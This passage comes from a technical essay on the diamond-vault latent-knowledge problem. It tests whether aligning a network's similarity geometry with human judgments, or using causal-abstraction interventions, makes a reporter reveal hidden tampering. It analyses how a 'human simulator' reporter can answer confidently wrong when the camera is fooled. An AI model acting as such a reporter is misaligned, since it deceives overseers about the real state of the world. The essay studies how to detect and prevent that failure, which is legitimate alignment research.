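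Suppose another network has lost D and encodes each situation as (0, C). Across the six pairs of different situations, its similarities correlate above 0.9999 with those in the table. People who judged only the camera's pictures would also produce nearly the same table. Both networks would therefore match human geometry almost perfectly, even though only the one that encodes D contains the fact the owner wants to know.

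Even an exact match in similarity geometry doesn't determine what a network answers. Suppose two networks share the encoding (0.1D, C), but one answers with ten times the first number and the other with the second number. Their similarity matrices are identical. Yet when a thief fools the camera, the first network answers "gone", as a direct translator would, and the second answers "present", as a human simulator would.

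The matrix Q can also change the table without changing any answer. If Q multiplies the first number by 10, the encoding becomes (D, C), and the weight needed to read D falls from 10 to 1. The cosine similarity between the safe diamond and the fooled camera then drops from 0.995 to 0.71.

The geometry still matters because it affects which readout a reporter is likely to learn. Suppose engineers train a linear reporter on the two situations that people can label, the safe diamond in view and the theft in plain sight, using 1 for "present" and 0 for "gone". They also penalise the sum of the reporter's squared weights, as in the complexity penalty discussed earlier. With a very small penalty, training finds the smallest weights that fit the labels.

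| Encoding | Weights the reporter learns | Its answer when the camera is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1D, C) | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (D, C) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (D, 0.1C) | 0.99 and 0.10 | 0.01 |

All three encodings contain the same information, and all three reporters fit the labels perfectly. On the hidden theft, the first reporter is confidently wrong, the second favors neither answer, and the third is right. Human-alignment training could therefore help or harm just by making D larger or smaller relative to C, without adding or removing information. Training on similarity judgments from people who see only the pictures would make D smaller.

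Networks learned better from few labels after AligNet's training, but rescaling alone could improve a probe's performance in this setting, because a probe with little data relies on large differences in the representation. Such gains are therefore not evidence that a network has acquired new concepts.

### Solutions that tie geometry to function

Some of the network's solutions do not have this freedom. Braun and colleagues identify two types, both of which keep certain numbers as small as possible. A minimum weight-norm solution has the smallest possible value of ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², the sum of all the squared weights. A minimum representation-norm solution has the smallest possible value of

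‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs, so that the first term is the sum of the squared hidden activations. Within each type, every solution to a given task has the same similarity matrix. In the task with the tree of categories, the minimum representation-norm matrix reproduces the tree. The minimum weight-norm matrix mixes the tree with similarities among the inputs, so comparing a network of one type with a network of the other gives an imperfect match even when they compute the same function.

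Robustness to parameter noise leads to minimum representation-norm solutions. If every weight fluctuates a little, the noise in W₂ causes output errors that grow with the activations W₂ multiplies, and the noise in W₁ causes output errors that grow with the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is the sum above plus a constant, so the most robust networks are those that minimise that sum.

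In the vault, the network that answers from D through the encoding (0.1D, C) has squared activations that sum to 2.02 across the four situations and a squared readout weight of 100, for a total of 102.02. The network that answers from C has a total of 3.02. The lowest possible total for either answer is about 2.83. A network that answers from D reaches this minimum by encoding D alone, at a strength of about 0.84. The safe diamond then has a similarity of 0 with the fooled camera and 0.71 with the failed camera. A network that answers from C reaches the minimum by encoding C alone, which swaps these two similarities. Under parameter noise, we can therefore tell from the geometry which variable the network uses. If something else holds the geometry at (0.1D, C), the same noise damages the network that answers from D far more.

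Noise in the inputs does not constrain the hidden geometry, because it penalises only the size of the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. Accuracy on new data also depends only on this product, so a network can be accurate and robust to noisy inputs while its hidden geometry remains arbitrary.

Parameter noise matters for brains because synapses fluctuate, and for artificial networks because common training methods tend to favour small weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why brains and networks often arrive at similar representations. They regard this as a bias in how systems learn, and warn against assuming that representation and function match without a specific reason.

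In a low-norm solution, a predictor's geometry would give D weight to the extent that D helps forecast the camera's images. But if a theft doesn't change what the camera will show, the forecast may hardly depend on D, even though D is what the owner cares about. Training that favors low-norm solutions would therefore make the geometry more informative about the predictor's computation without necessarily making it more human-like.

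### Nonlinear networks

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's input, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still classified every training image as before. They also changed the similarity matrix of such a network in ways that preserved its output exactly. Most of these altered networks deteriorated faster than the original when the researchers added noise to the parameters, as the linear theory predicts.

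Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a general account for networks with one hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same for every possible input. Theiss and colleagues show that a broad class of these symmetries affects the hidden layer through combinations of just three operations and their inverses:

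- **Addition.** A new neuron with an outgoing weight of zero contributes to the similarity matrix but not to the output.
- **Duplication.** Two copies of a neuron that share its outgoing weight produce the same output as the original, but they double its contribution to the similarity matrix.
- **Scaling.** If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights triple and its outgoing weights fall to a third, its contribution to the similarity matrix grows ninefold.

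The similarity matrix then splits into two parts:

HᵀH = Σ γ_f f fᵀ + Σ γ_u u uᵀ.

Each f lists the activations, across the inputs, of one neuron needed to compute the function. Each u lists the activations of a neuron whose contribution to the output is zero or can be dispensed with. In a ReLU network, the weights γ can be any positive numbers. Computing the function therefore requires the features in f to be present in some form, but it does not determine how strongly they affect the similarity matrix.

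Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron networks on XOR, a task in which the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six different networks that solved it. They fell into two families, and similarity matrices from opposite families were almost uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family, added a neuron that had no effect on the output, duplicated that neuron and scaled up both copies. This moved the network's geometry close to that of the other family without changing what the network computed.

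Whatever function a ReLU network computes, with enough neurons it can in general reach a correlation arbitrarily close to 1, or to −1, with any reference geometry, including a human one. This holds when the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of values in each input, which is common with photographs. For P inputs, P(P−1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS, this is about 1.7 million, far more than a typical layer has, though fewer may be enough.

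A penalty that compares similarity matrices could therefore fall almost to zero without any change in what the network computes. This is the strongest argument that human-alignment training might make a network only superficially human-like. But the theorem shows only that such solutions exist, not that gradient descent finds them. Limited width and a pressure toward small weights would favor solutions that reuse the network's existing neurons.

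As in the linear case, choosing the solution with the smallest weights restores the link between geometry and function. Under certain conditions, this choice removes the contributions of unneeded neurons and weights each remaining feature by how much it contributes to the output. Theiss and colleagues have not shown that their symmetries cover every way of implementing a function, and they do not describe how changes in one layer of a deep network can compensate for changes in another.

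They use these results to question Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible implementations. If the principle held for trained networks, a sufficiently demanding task might force them all toward one geometry. Theiss and colleagues argue that developers usually enlarge the network along with the task, so the number of possible implementations need not shrink. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues for strong alignment, but for *minimal* solutions to hard tasks. The disagreement is therefore partly about how close training comes to minimal solutions.

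### What trained networks emphasise

These proofs concern only what is possible, but experiments reviewed in *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that ordinary training produces a similar mismatch. Most of the experiments first appeared in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024).

In the main experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two independent answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way, with a linear readout from its last hidden layer. Even so, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%.

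This difference made similarity analysis misleading. A network that had learned both tasks looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy task, and very different from one that had learned only the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look very similar even to each other. In a related comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

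Lampinen and colleagues attribute the bias largely to two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the representation. Training the hard task first reduced the bias. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own pattern of similarities, and a single network may use a mixture of them. This spreads the feature over many dimensions and makes it less consistent across networks.

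Similar biases appeared in other kinds of network and generally persisted under weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small. The usual pressure toward small weights may therefore not bring real networks close enough to the solutions in which geometry reflects function. How strongly networks represented a feature also depended on how common it was in the data. In the vault, what the camera shows is easy to compute and matters in every training example, whereas successful tampering is rare and hard to infer. If the same biases hold there, a predictor would represent C strongly and D weakly, much like the encoding (0.1D, C).

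Lampinen and colleagues discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result stays encrypted, so a system could carry out an orderly computation while its representations reveal nothing obvious about it. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which they take as a hint that efficiency pushes real systems toward simpler formats.

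Andrew Lampinen also co-wrote the AligNet study, so these warnings come from someone who has worked on human-alignment training himself. He and his coauthors still find similarity analysis useful. In their main experiment, the network that had learned both tasks looked like the network that had learned the easy one because both performed the easy computation. The analysis was misleading only in making it seem that the first network did nothing else.

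Human-like geometry can also appear in a model that cannot use the category that seems to explain it. People find it easier to tell two speech sounds apart when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary, even if the physical difference is no larger. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a similar effect in how all six language models tested represent numbers. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 lay further apart than the difference in their size would predict, while 15 showed no such effect. But the Llama, Mistral and Phi models could not sort numbers by how many digits they had when asked. Cacioli concludes that a change in the written form of the input can produce the geometry without explicit knowledge of the category.

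### Why high scores can miss a variable

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how much a high similarity score guarantees by adjusting random numbers to score as high as possible against recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. The researchers raised CKA, the score that compares whole similarity matrices, almost to its maximum of 1, but a decoder was still less accurate at identifying which feature the monkey was attending to from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings.

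The reason is that CKA depends on the *square* of the variance in each direction. Suppose λᵢ is the variance of a representation along its i-th principal component, one of the perpendicular directions that together account for all its variation. If noise of equal variance replaces component k, then

CKA between the old and new versions ≈ (Σ λᵢ² without component k) / (Σ λᵢ² over all components).

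In the encoding (0.1D, C), D contributes 1% as much variance as C, so replacing D with noise lowers CKA only to about 0.9999. Normalised Bures similarity, a related measure that uses the variances without squaring them, falls to about 0.99. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other and measures the remaining angle, falls to about 0.91. The choice of measure matters, but no fixed threshold is safe. Cloos and colleagues found that an angular Procrustes score above 0.5 might be good for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

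Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) explain in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how far the answers decoded from two representations agree. For a given question, one fits the best linear readout to each representation, with a penalty on large weights, and compares the two sets of answers. CKA equals the average agreement over a broad range of random questions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Questions whose answers the representations encode strongly contribute most to the average.

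Two representations can have high average agreement across questions and still disagree on the one question an owner cares about. The encodings (0.1D, C) and (0, C) agree completely about C and not at all about D, yet their CKA is above 0.9999. Harvey and colleagues also define a score for the question on which two representations agree least, which is closer to what the owner needs. They suggest that researchers interested in a particular question could measure agreement on it directly. For a hidden theft, however, this would require knowing the correct answers.

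### What a strong match guarantees

*Contravariance Theory* notes that if two representations have a linear CKA of exactly 1, the Procrustes error between them is zero. This means that one is a rotation or reflection of the other, apart from their overall position and scale. Any linear readout that works on one therefore has a counterpart that works equally well on the other, at least for the inputs in the comparison.

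Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a more general result. They start from the idea that information is only useful to someone who can extract it. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation Z provides about an answer Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

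where H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest prediction loss that a predictor in V can achieve using Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without Z. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of the same input X are *representationally similar* under V if

I_V(X → Z₂ | Z₁) = I_V(X → Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

This means that once a predictor in V has one representation, the original input doesn't help it predict the other. When each representation is a fixed function of the input, predictors in V can reconstruct either one from the other without loss. The representations are *functionally similar* for a question if neither adds usable information about the answer beyond what the other provides.

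Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity for every question whose answer depends only on the input. They reconstruct Z₂ from Z₁ and then apply a readout designed for Z₂ to answer the question. This requires V to be closed under composition, meaning that applying one of its maps after another gives a map that is also in V. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two representations can contain the same information about one question and differ in everything else.

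The experiments covered 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, a simple map reconstructed each layer from the other, and the reconstruction score was the lower of the two shares of variance recovered. The first part of one network was also connected to the last part of the other to measure how much accuracy remained. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also kept their accuracy. In fully connected networks, CKA and representational similarity analysis closely tracked a version of the reconstruction score (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). The experiments did not include transformers, the design behind most language models.

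This result is compatible with the proofs by Braun and colleagues because they use "function" to mean the output a network actually produces, while Almudévar and Ortega use it to mean the answers a suitable readout could produce. The two vault networks that share the encoding (0.1D, C) are functionally similar in the second sense, since a suitable readout could recover either D or C from each network. They still give different answers because one uses D and the other uses C.

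Equally readable systems can still differ in their internal organisation. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that changed this organisation in a system while keeping its scores on decoding-based measures matched. Finding out which variable a network uses requires changing its activations and observing the effect, as interchange interventions do.

The guarantee also requires lossless reconstruction, so a score close to 1 is not enough. A linear map from (0, C) can reconstruct 99% of the variance of (0.1D, C), but the missing 1% contains all of the network's information about the diamond.

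For human-alignment training, exact similarity could be worse than approximate similarity. People who see only the camera's picture represent the safe diamond and the fooled camera in the same way. If their representation could reproduce a network's without loss, the network would also have to represent the two situations identically, and no readout could recover D. A slightly imperfect match leaves room for D but does not guarantee that the network contains it.

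## Do human judgments contain enough information to pick out the right concepts?

A network can match human similarity geometry in many ways, but this would matter less if a large collection of judgments ruled most of them out. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tests how much the THINGS judgments rule out. Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan generated artificial judgments from a known network and checked whether the usual method of comparison could identify that network.

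### Recovering a known model

Avitan and Golan fitted a matrix W to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices for each of 20 vision models that differed in design and training, much as Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted AligNet's teacher. The fit raised the models' accuracy on new pictures from 37–54% to 51–60%, and no single model was significantly more accurate than the rest. They also adjusted each model's temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do.

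They then chose one fitted model as the source and sampled its answers to new random triplets, one answer per triplet. Starting from the original representations, they fitted a new W for each of the 20 models, including the source, to some of these answers. A run succeeded if the source predicted the remaining answers better than any other model. Each model served as the source 30 times, giving 600 runs for each amount of data.

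Random guessing would identify the source in 5% of runs. With a few thousand training triplets, the method identified it in under 20%, and with 100,000, in under half. Even with 4.2 million triplets, success levelled off below 80%, and near 70% when the researchers added ten more models. The method also had trouble with broader questions. It identified the source's kind of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) in 73.7% of runs, and its kind of architecture in 70.3%, although there were only two kinds of architecture.

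A success rate of nearly 80% among 20 candidates shows that the judgments contain a lot of information. But the test was easier than a real comparison, where the judgments come from a human mind that is not among the candidates. Human-alignment training also searches a far larger space than a list of 20 networks. Even the wrong network might have the right concepts, though, since two networks with different designs could both represent diamonds as people do.

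### Why the wrong model can win

Fitting W changes a model's geometry, and the models it changed most were the hardest to recover. One version of CLIP changed least and often scored best on data that another model had produced. A likely reason is that the fit penalises large changes. A source model that needed a large change to match people has to make it again using only noisy answers, while a model that started close to the human geometry needs a smaller change.

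Recovery was also worse when the source's fitted representation had a high effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions contribute substantially to the variation. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component,

effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Four directions with equal variance have an effective dimensionality of 4. In the two-variable vault, where D is whether the diamond is present and C is whether the camera shows it, the encoding (0.1D, C) has two directions but an effective dimensionality of only 1.02. The fit reduced CLIP's effective dimensionality from 47 to 16 but raised EfficientNet B7's from 138 to 218. With more directions, the source probably has more to relearn from the same number of answers. Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every model to 500 features, so the number of adjustable parameters was not the cause. These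 explanations come from a regression on only 20 models, so they are less certain than the failure itself.

The researchers could make the source easier to identify by restricting W, for example by letting it rescale a model's features but not mix them. The models then predicted human choices less well. Without fitting, the models kept their own geometries and were easiest to tell apart, but predicted worst. A designer who chooses the method with the highest predictive accuracy therefore learns the least about which model is right. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes the related point that a chosen similarity measure is not guaranteed in advance to correspond to psychologically meaningful structure.

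Avitan and Golan recommend collecting judgments about stimuli on which the candidate models disagree, rather than just collecting more judgments. Average scores are a poor guide to where models disagree. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that two models can have the same average while doing well on different stimuli. In the vault, a network that tracks D and one that tracks C disagree when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. But people who see only the picture will agree with the network that tracks C.

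### Situations that look the same

This leads to a limit that more data cannot remove. Let s be a vault with a safe diamond and s′ a vault in which a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera. The two produce the same picture. If judges see both pictures alongside a third, t, they are as likely to pair t with s as with s′. Let h(s) be the network's representation of s, and let S(s, t) = h(s) · h(t) be the similarity that training adjusts. Under the softmax formula that AligNet uses, the network can reproduce the judges' probabilities exactly only if S(s, t) = S(s′, t), which means that

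(h(s) − h(s′)) · h(t) = 0

for every other situation t. The difference between the two vaults must be at right angles to everything else the layer represents.

Suppose engineers now train a linear reporter on labelled examples of other situations, with a penalty on its squared weights. Its learned weights are a linear combination of the representations of its training examples. Each of those representations is orthogonal to h(s) − h(s′), so the reporter gives the same answer for the safe vault and the robbed one, even if its training examples include other hidden thefts with correct labels.

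If the judges also rate the two vaults as no less similar to each other than each is to itself, an exact match requires

‖h(s) − h(s′)‖² = S(s, s) − 2S(s, s′) + S(s′, s′) = 0.

The two representations are then identical, so the matched layer has lost D in this case.

Designers might avoid this by collecting judgments only about situations that people understand, such as the safe diamond in view and the theft in plain sight. Suppose the network encodes each situation as (aD, cC), where a and c set the strengths of the two variables. The safe diamond's similarity with itself is then a² + c², and every similarity involving the visible theft is 0. All encodings with a² + c² = 1 therefore match these judgments equally well, including D alone, C alone and (0.6D, 0.8C).

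These encodings lead to different answers about a hidden theft. If a reporter learns the smallest weights that fit the two labelled situations, its answer when the camera is fooled will be c², where 1 means "present" and 0 means "gone". The answer is 0 if the network encodes D alone, 0.64 if it encodes the mixture, and 1 if it encodes C alone. The judgments are consistent with any of these encodings, so which one the network uses must depend on something else, such as the predictor's forecasting task.

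### Telling the judges what happened

The most natural reply is to give the judges the facts they cannot see. People can judge the same objects by something other than appearance. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, assigned 695 students to six groups, which judged triplets from the same 190 THINGS objects. Two groups judged what the objects looked like, two judged what they were for, and two judged where one would find them. For each question, one group saw pictures and the other read only the objects' names.

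The three questions produced different similarity structures. For example, a chick belongs with a parrot when the question is about concepts, but with a tractor when it is about places, because a chick and a tractor could both be on a farm. The study's design partly guaranteed this result, since the instructions included worked examples with the correct choice and the researchers excluded students who failed several checks. More usefully, the groups that read names produced structures similar to those of the groups that saw pictures, at least when they answered the same question.

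Designers could therefore describe a hidden theft to the judges in words. Full sentences also seem to convey most of what matters about a scene. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs by similarity and, separately, captions of the same photographs. The average arrangements of photographs and captions had a correlation of 0.781. A judge who reads "a replica on a pedestal; the real diamond is gone" could group the scene with other thefts, which would give D a place in the target.

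But someone has to know about the theft to write the description. The derivation also applies to informed judges if we replace the camera's picture with everything they know. Two situations they cannot tell apart will still get the same similarity judgments. Informed judges still help, because a network trained on many known deceptions might represent an unknown one in the same way. The judgments don't require it to, though, and someone who can describe a theft to judges could also label it for the reporter directly.

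### Softer and partial matching

An exact match is an extreme case, and real training adds a penalty that the network can trade against its main task. Suppose the network encodes each situation as (aD, C), and the target comes from people who see only the camera's picture. Summed over all 16 entries of the similarity matrix, the squared differences from the target come to 4a⁴. Suppose also that the predictor needs D for its forecasts and reads it with a weight of 1/a, and that training penalises the square of this weight. The total penalty is then

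4λa⁴ + μ/a²,

where λ sets the strength of human-alignment training and μ the cost of large weights. The total is lowest when a = (μ/8λ)^(1/6). The table starts from the λ at which a equals 1 and shows what a linear reporter would answer about a hidden theft if it learned from the two easy situations.

| Strength of human-alignment training | Strength of D (a) | Reporter's answer when the camera is fooled |
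|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10λ | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000λ | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000λ | 0.10 | 0.99 |

In this example, training has to become a million times stronger to shrink D tenfold, so a soft penalty is unlikely to erase a fact that the predictor uses. But long before that point, the penalty makes D weak enough for the reporter to rely mostly on the camera. If the forecasts do not depend on D, μ is effectively zero and even a small penalty removes D.

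Engineers could also match only some of the network's layers, or only some dimensions of one layer, and leave D in the rest. This protects D, but human-alignment training was meant to make human concepts easy to find, and D would now be in a part of the network that the training had not organised. A reporter that read only the matched part would miss the theft, and one that read everything would still have to solve the original translation problem for exactly the facts that people cannot check.

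Partial matching might still help with the more modest goal of detecting differences that people can't see. If the matched dimensions held everything visible to people, engineers could look for pairs of situations that agree on those dimensions and differ on others. They still wouldn't know whether the difference was in the diamond or the temperature of a wire.

### Similarity depends on context

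So far the derivation has treated human similarity as a single fixed table. In the 1970s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that no one definition captures what makes things alike, and the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people's similarity judgments change with context. Among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the odd one out is the dog if we are thinking about vehicles and the canoe if we are thinking about animals. When people saw these three with a picture of a deer, they chose the canoe.

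*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* describes a model that takes such context into account. It replaces the usual inner product with

S(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of two pictures, and A_c is a matrix that the model computes from the context picture c. The matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so that a deer can make animals count for more and vehicles for less. The researchers trained it on about a million triplets and tested it on another 126,000. Three AligNet models chose the human answer 57–58% of the time. Fitting a fixed transformation to the new task raised this to 59–60%, and adding context raised it to 67–69%.

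The size of this gain partly reflects how the researchers built the triplets. The original participants saw eight pictures around a central one and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers made triplets from each trial by combining the two chosen pictures with an unchosen one, which counted as the odd one out. The central picture served as the context, so a model without it lacked part of the question people had answered. Judgments made without such a reference picture may depend less on context.

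Even so, a designer who wants a network to match human similarity judgments must decide which context the judges should have in mind. People valuing jewels for an insurer would rate a replica as very different from a real diamond, while people choosing props for a film might rate the two as similar. The right context could make D much more prominent, because a suitable A_c can turn the encoding (0.1D, C) into (D, C). But no A_c can restore a D that the representation lacks, and changing the context will not help judges distinguish two vaults if they have the same information about both.

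### Whose similarities should the network match?

People also differ from one another, and not only because their answers are noisy. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* had participants rate the similarity of common animals and of politicians more than once, so that real differences between people could be separated from inconsistency in each person's answers. Its statistical analysis favours explanations with few concepts, but still found several distinct concepts behind the same word.

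*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) reviews evidence that people agree with themselves much more than with each other, and that they are largely unaware of the difference. Judgments tend to vary more for abstract concepts than for concrete ones, so people may well disagree more about "tampering" than about "diamond". Durstewitz and Buehler also collected short definitions from 125 people. The definitions predicted people's own judgments about what falls under a concept with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of 89% set by people's consistency.

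People also draw the same concept in different ways. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from an online game with players in 236 countries and territories. Most concepts had a few recurring forms, with a median of two. For example, some people drew a whole pizza and others a slice. People in countries with similar values tended to draw similar sketches. But not all of this variation reflects different concepts. Sketches of fish also split into two forms, facing left or right, and players had only 20 seconds to draw something that a neural network would recognise.

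Averaging over people hides this variation. In the study of photographs and captions, the correlation of 0.781 between average arrangements fell to 0.161 when Simkova and colleagues compared individuals. Some of the drop is due to noise, which averaging removes, but averaging also removes real differences between people. A stable average therefore doesn't show that people agree. In *Food, mammals, & countries*, average similarities had reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.97, so another group of the same size would produce nearly the same average, even if that average described no individual in either group.

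Training on an average can bring a model closer to every individual without capturing how they differ. In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, training models of eight people's brain responses on either a general or a personal similarity target made them agree better, on average, with each person's own judgments. With personal targets, people who judged pictures alike also tended to have similar models (a correlation of 0.508), but with the general target there was no significant relationship (−0.099). The sample is small, but it shows that the choice of target can matter even for ordinary photographs.

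It would matter more in the vault, where people may differ in what they know. Suppose one judge in ten is a jeweller who recognises a replica and judges similarity by D, while the other nine judge by C. If D′ and C′ are the values in a second situation, the average similarity between the two situations is

0.1 × DD′ + 0.9 × CC′.

A network can match this exactly with an encoding in which a² = 0.1 and c² = 0.9. A reporter trained on the two easy situations will then answer c², or 0.9, when a replica is on the pedestal. This is the share of judges the replica fooled, so the reporter has become a human simulator for the whole group. Matching only the jeweller's judgments would give the right answer, but the designers would have to know in advance whose judgments to trust, and for some thefts there may be no such person.

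## When does a model's concept play the same causal role as a human one?

Similarity judgments show which situations people group together, but not what people expect to happen when one thing in a situation changes. Anyone who understands what the diamond is knows that stealing it makes "the diamond is in the vault" false, whatever the camera shows. This suggests another criterion, by which a model has a human concept if some part of its activations plays the same causal role. A part plays the same role if changing it has the effects that a human model of the situation predicts. This criterion concerns what the network computes, which its similarity geometry generally does not determine.

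### Copying one variable from another situation

To apply the criterion, researchers first write the human account down as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule that computes each one from others. A neural network is a causal model too, with its activations as the variables. Causal abstraction is the relation that holds between them when the human model is an accurate simplification of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it through an alignment, which gives each human variable its own group of activations and a function that reads the variable's value from them. The human model abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the human model:

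τ(N after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i).

Here N and H are the states that the network and the human model reach on the same input, τ translates the network's state into human variables, and ω translates the intervention.

The usual intervention is a swap, called an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a base input b and a source input s. They then run it on b again, but replace one group of activations with its values from the run on s and let the rest of the network compute as usual. They make the same swap in the human model and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs (b, s) for which the two outputs agree.

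In the human model of the two-variable vault, D, the diamond's presence, determines the answer, and C determines the camera's picture. The two networks from earlier share the encoding (0.1D, C), but one answers from the first number and the other from the second. Both produce the picture from the second number, so copying in the first number from another situation never changes the picture. The table shows how each network answers questions about the diamond.

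| Situation | Human causal model | Network that answers from D | Network that answers from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fooled, no swap | gone | gone | present |
| Camera fooled, D copied from the safe case | present | present | present |
| Safe case, D copied from the fooled camera | gone | gone | present |

In the second row, the answer should flip from "gone" to "present" while the picture stays the same. The network that answers from C gives "present" both before and after the swap. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect this error because it measures only the output after the swap, which happens to be correct. The swap in the third row exposes the error. Over all 16 pairs of situations, the network that answers from D scores 100% and the network that answers from C scores 50%.

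Swaps can expose a reporter that uses C even when ordinary labels cannot. The labels for the safe diamond and the theft in plain sight both fit such a reporter. But copying the first number of the theft's encoding into the safe case produces (0, 1), which otherwise occurs only in a hidden theft. The human model supplies the correct output for this encoding, so nobody has to stage or detect a hidden theft. On the four pairs that these two ordinary situations allow, the network that answers from C still scores only 50%.

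But a swap tests only what the copied number does after it is copied. Suppose another network encodes each situation as (C, C), answers from the first copy and produces the picture from the second. If we align the first copy with D, the network passes every swap between the two ordinary situations, because C and D agree in both. In a hidden theft, however, the first copy is 1 and the network wrongly answers "present". Across all 16 pairs of situations, it scores 50%. A variable's causal role includes what sets its value as well as what it changes, and swaps can check what sets it only when people know the truth about the source situation.

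### Looking for a variable in a trained network

Networks rarely keep a concept in a few dedicated neurons, so researchers often look for it in a combination of many. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a method called distributed alignment search. It replaces the activations h_b of the base run with

h_new = h_b + RᵀR(h_s − h_b),

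where h_s holds the activations of the source run and the rows of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap changes these k directions and leaves all others alone. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network, until the outputs after swaps match those of the causal model as closely as possible.

They applied the method to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, the model represented each number in a separate location. By layer 11, only the total remained. In between, the best partial account was that the model had added the first two numbers and still represented the third separately, but no partial account was fully accurate.

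The hypothesis that a group of 256 directions holds the total scored perfectly at every layer. This tells us little, because it amounts to saying that something in the layer determines the output. A high score is informative only if the causal model makes a claim that could have been wrong. Pîslar and colleagues found a trade-off between how many inputs a hypothesis specifies intermediate steps for and how accurately it describes the network. For the vault, a human model whose only variable is "whatever determines the answer" would pass in both a direct translator and a human simulator.

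### Training a network to use a concept

Instead of searching for a concept, engineers can choose a place for it and train the network to use that place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call this interchange intervention training. It minimises

loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of the discrepancy between H's output and N's output after the same swap,

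usually together with the ordinary task loss. The correction passes back through both runs. It changes how the network uses the copied activations in the base run, and how it computed them in the source run. If this loss reaches zero, the human model is a causal abstraction of the network.

A small example shows how a network can give only correct answers and still fail. It should output "true" only when both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are true, which we write as 1. It computes

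h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. When both inputs are true, the sum is 1.05, and for every other input it is at most 0.55. The human model says that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. Suppose we copy h₁ from a run in which only x₁ is true into a run in which only x₂ is true. Both variables should now count as true, but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and the output is "false". The network had been relying on the small amount of the other input that each hidden value carried. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one swap raised this to 100% without changing the answer to any ordinary input.

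The largest effects appeared in a task with four handwritten digits in a grid, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training set left out certain digits in certain positions, and the test set used those combinations. Geiger and colleagues compared their method with three others: standard training, training with extra examples made by swapping digits between pictures, and training that made each digit readable by a linear classifier from the quarter of the layer above it.

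| Training | Correct answers on the test set | Interchange intervention accuracy on the test set |
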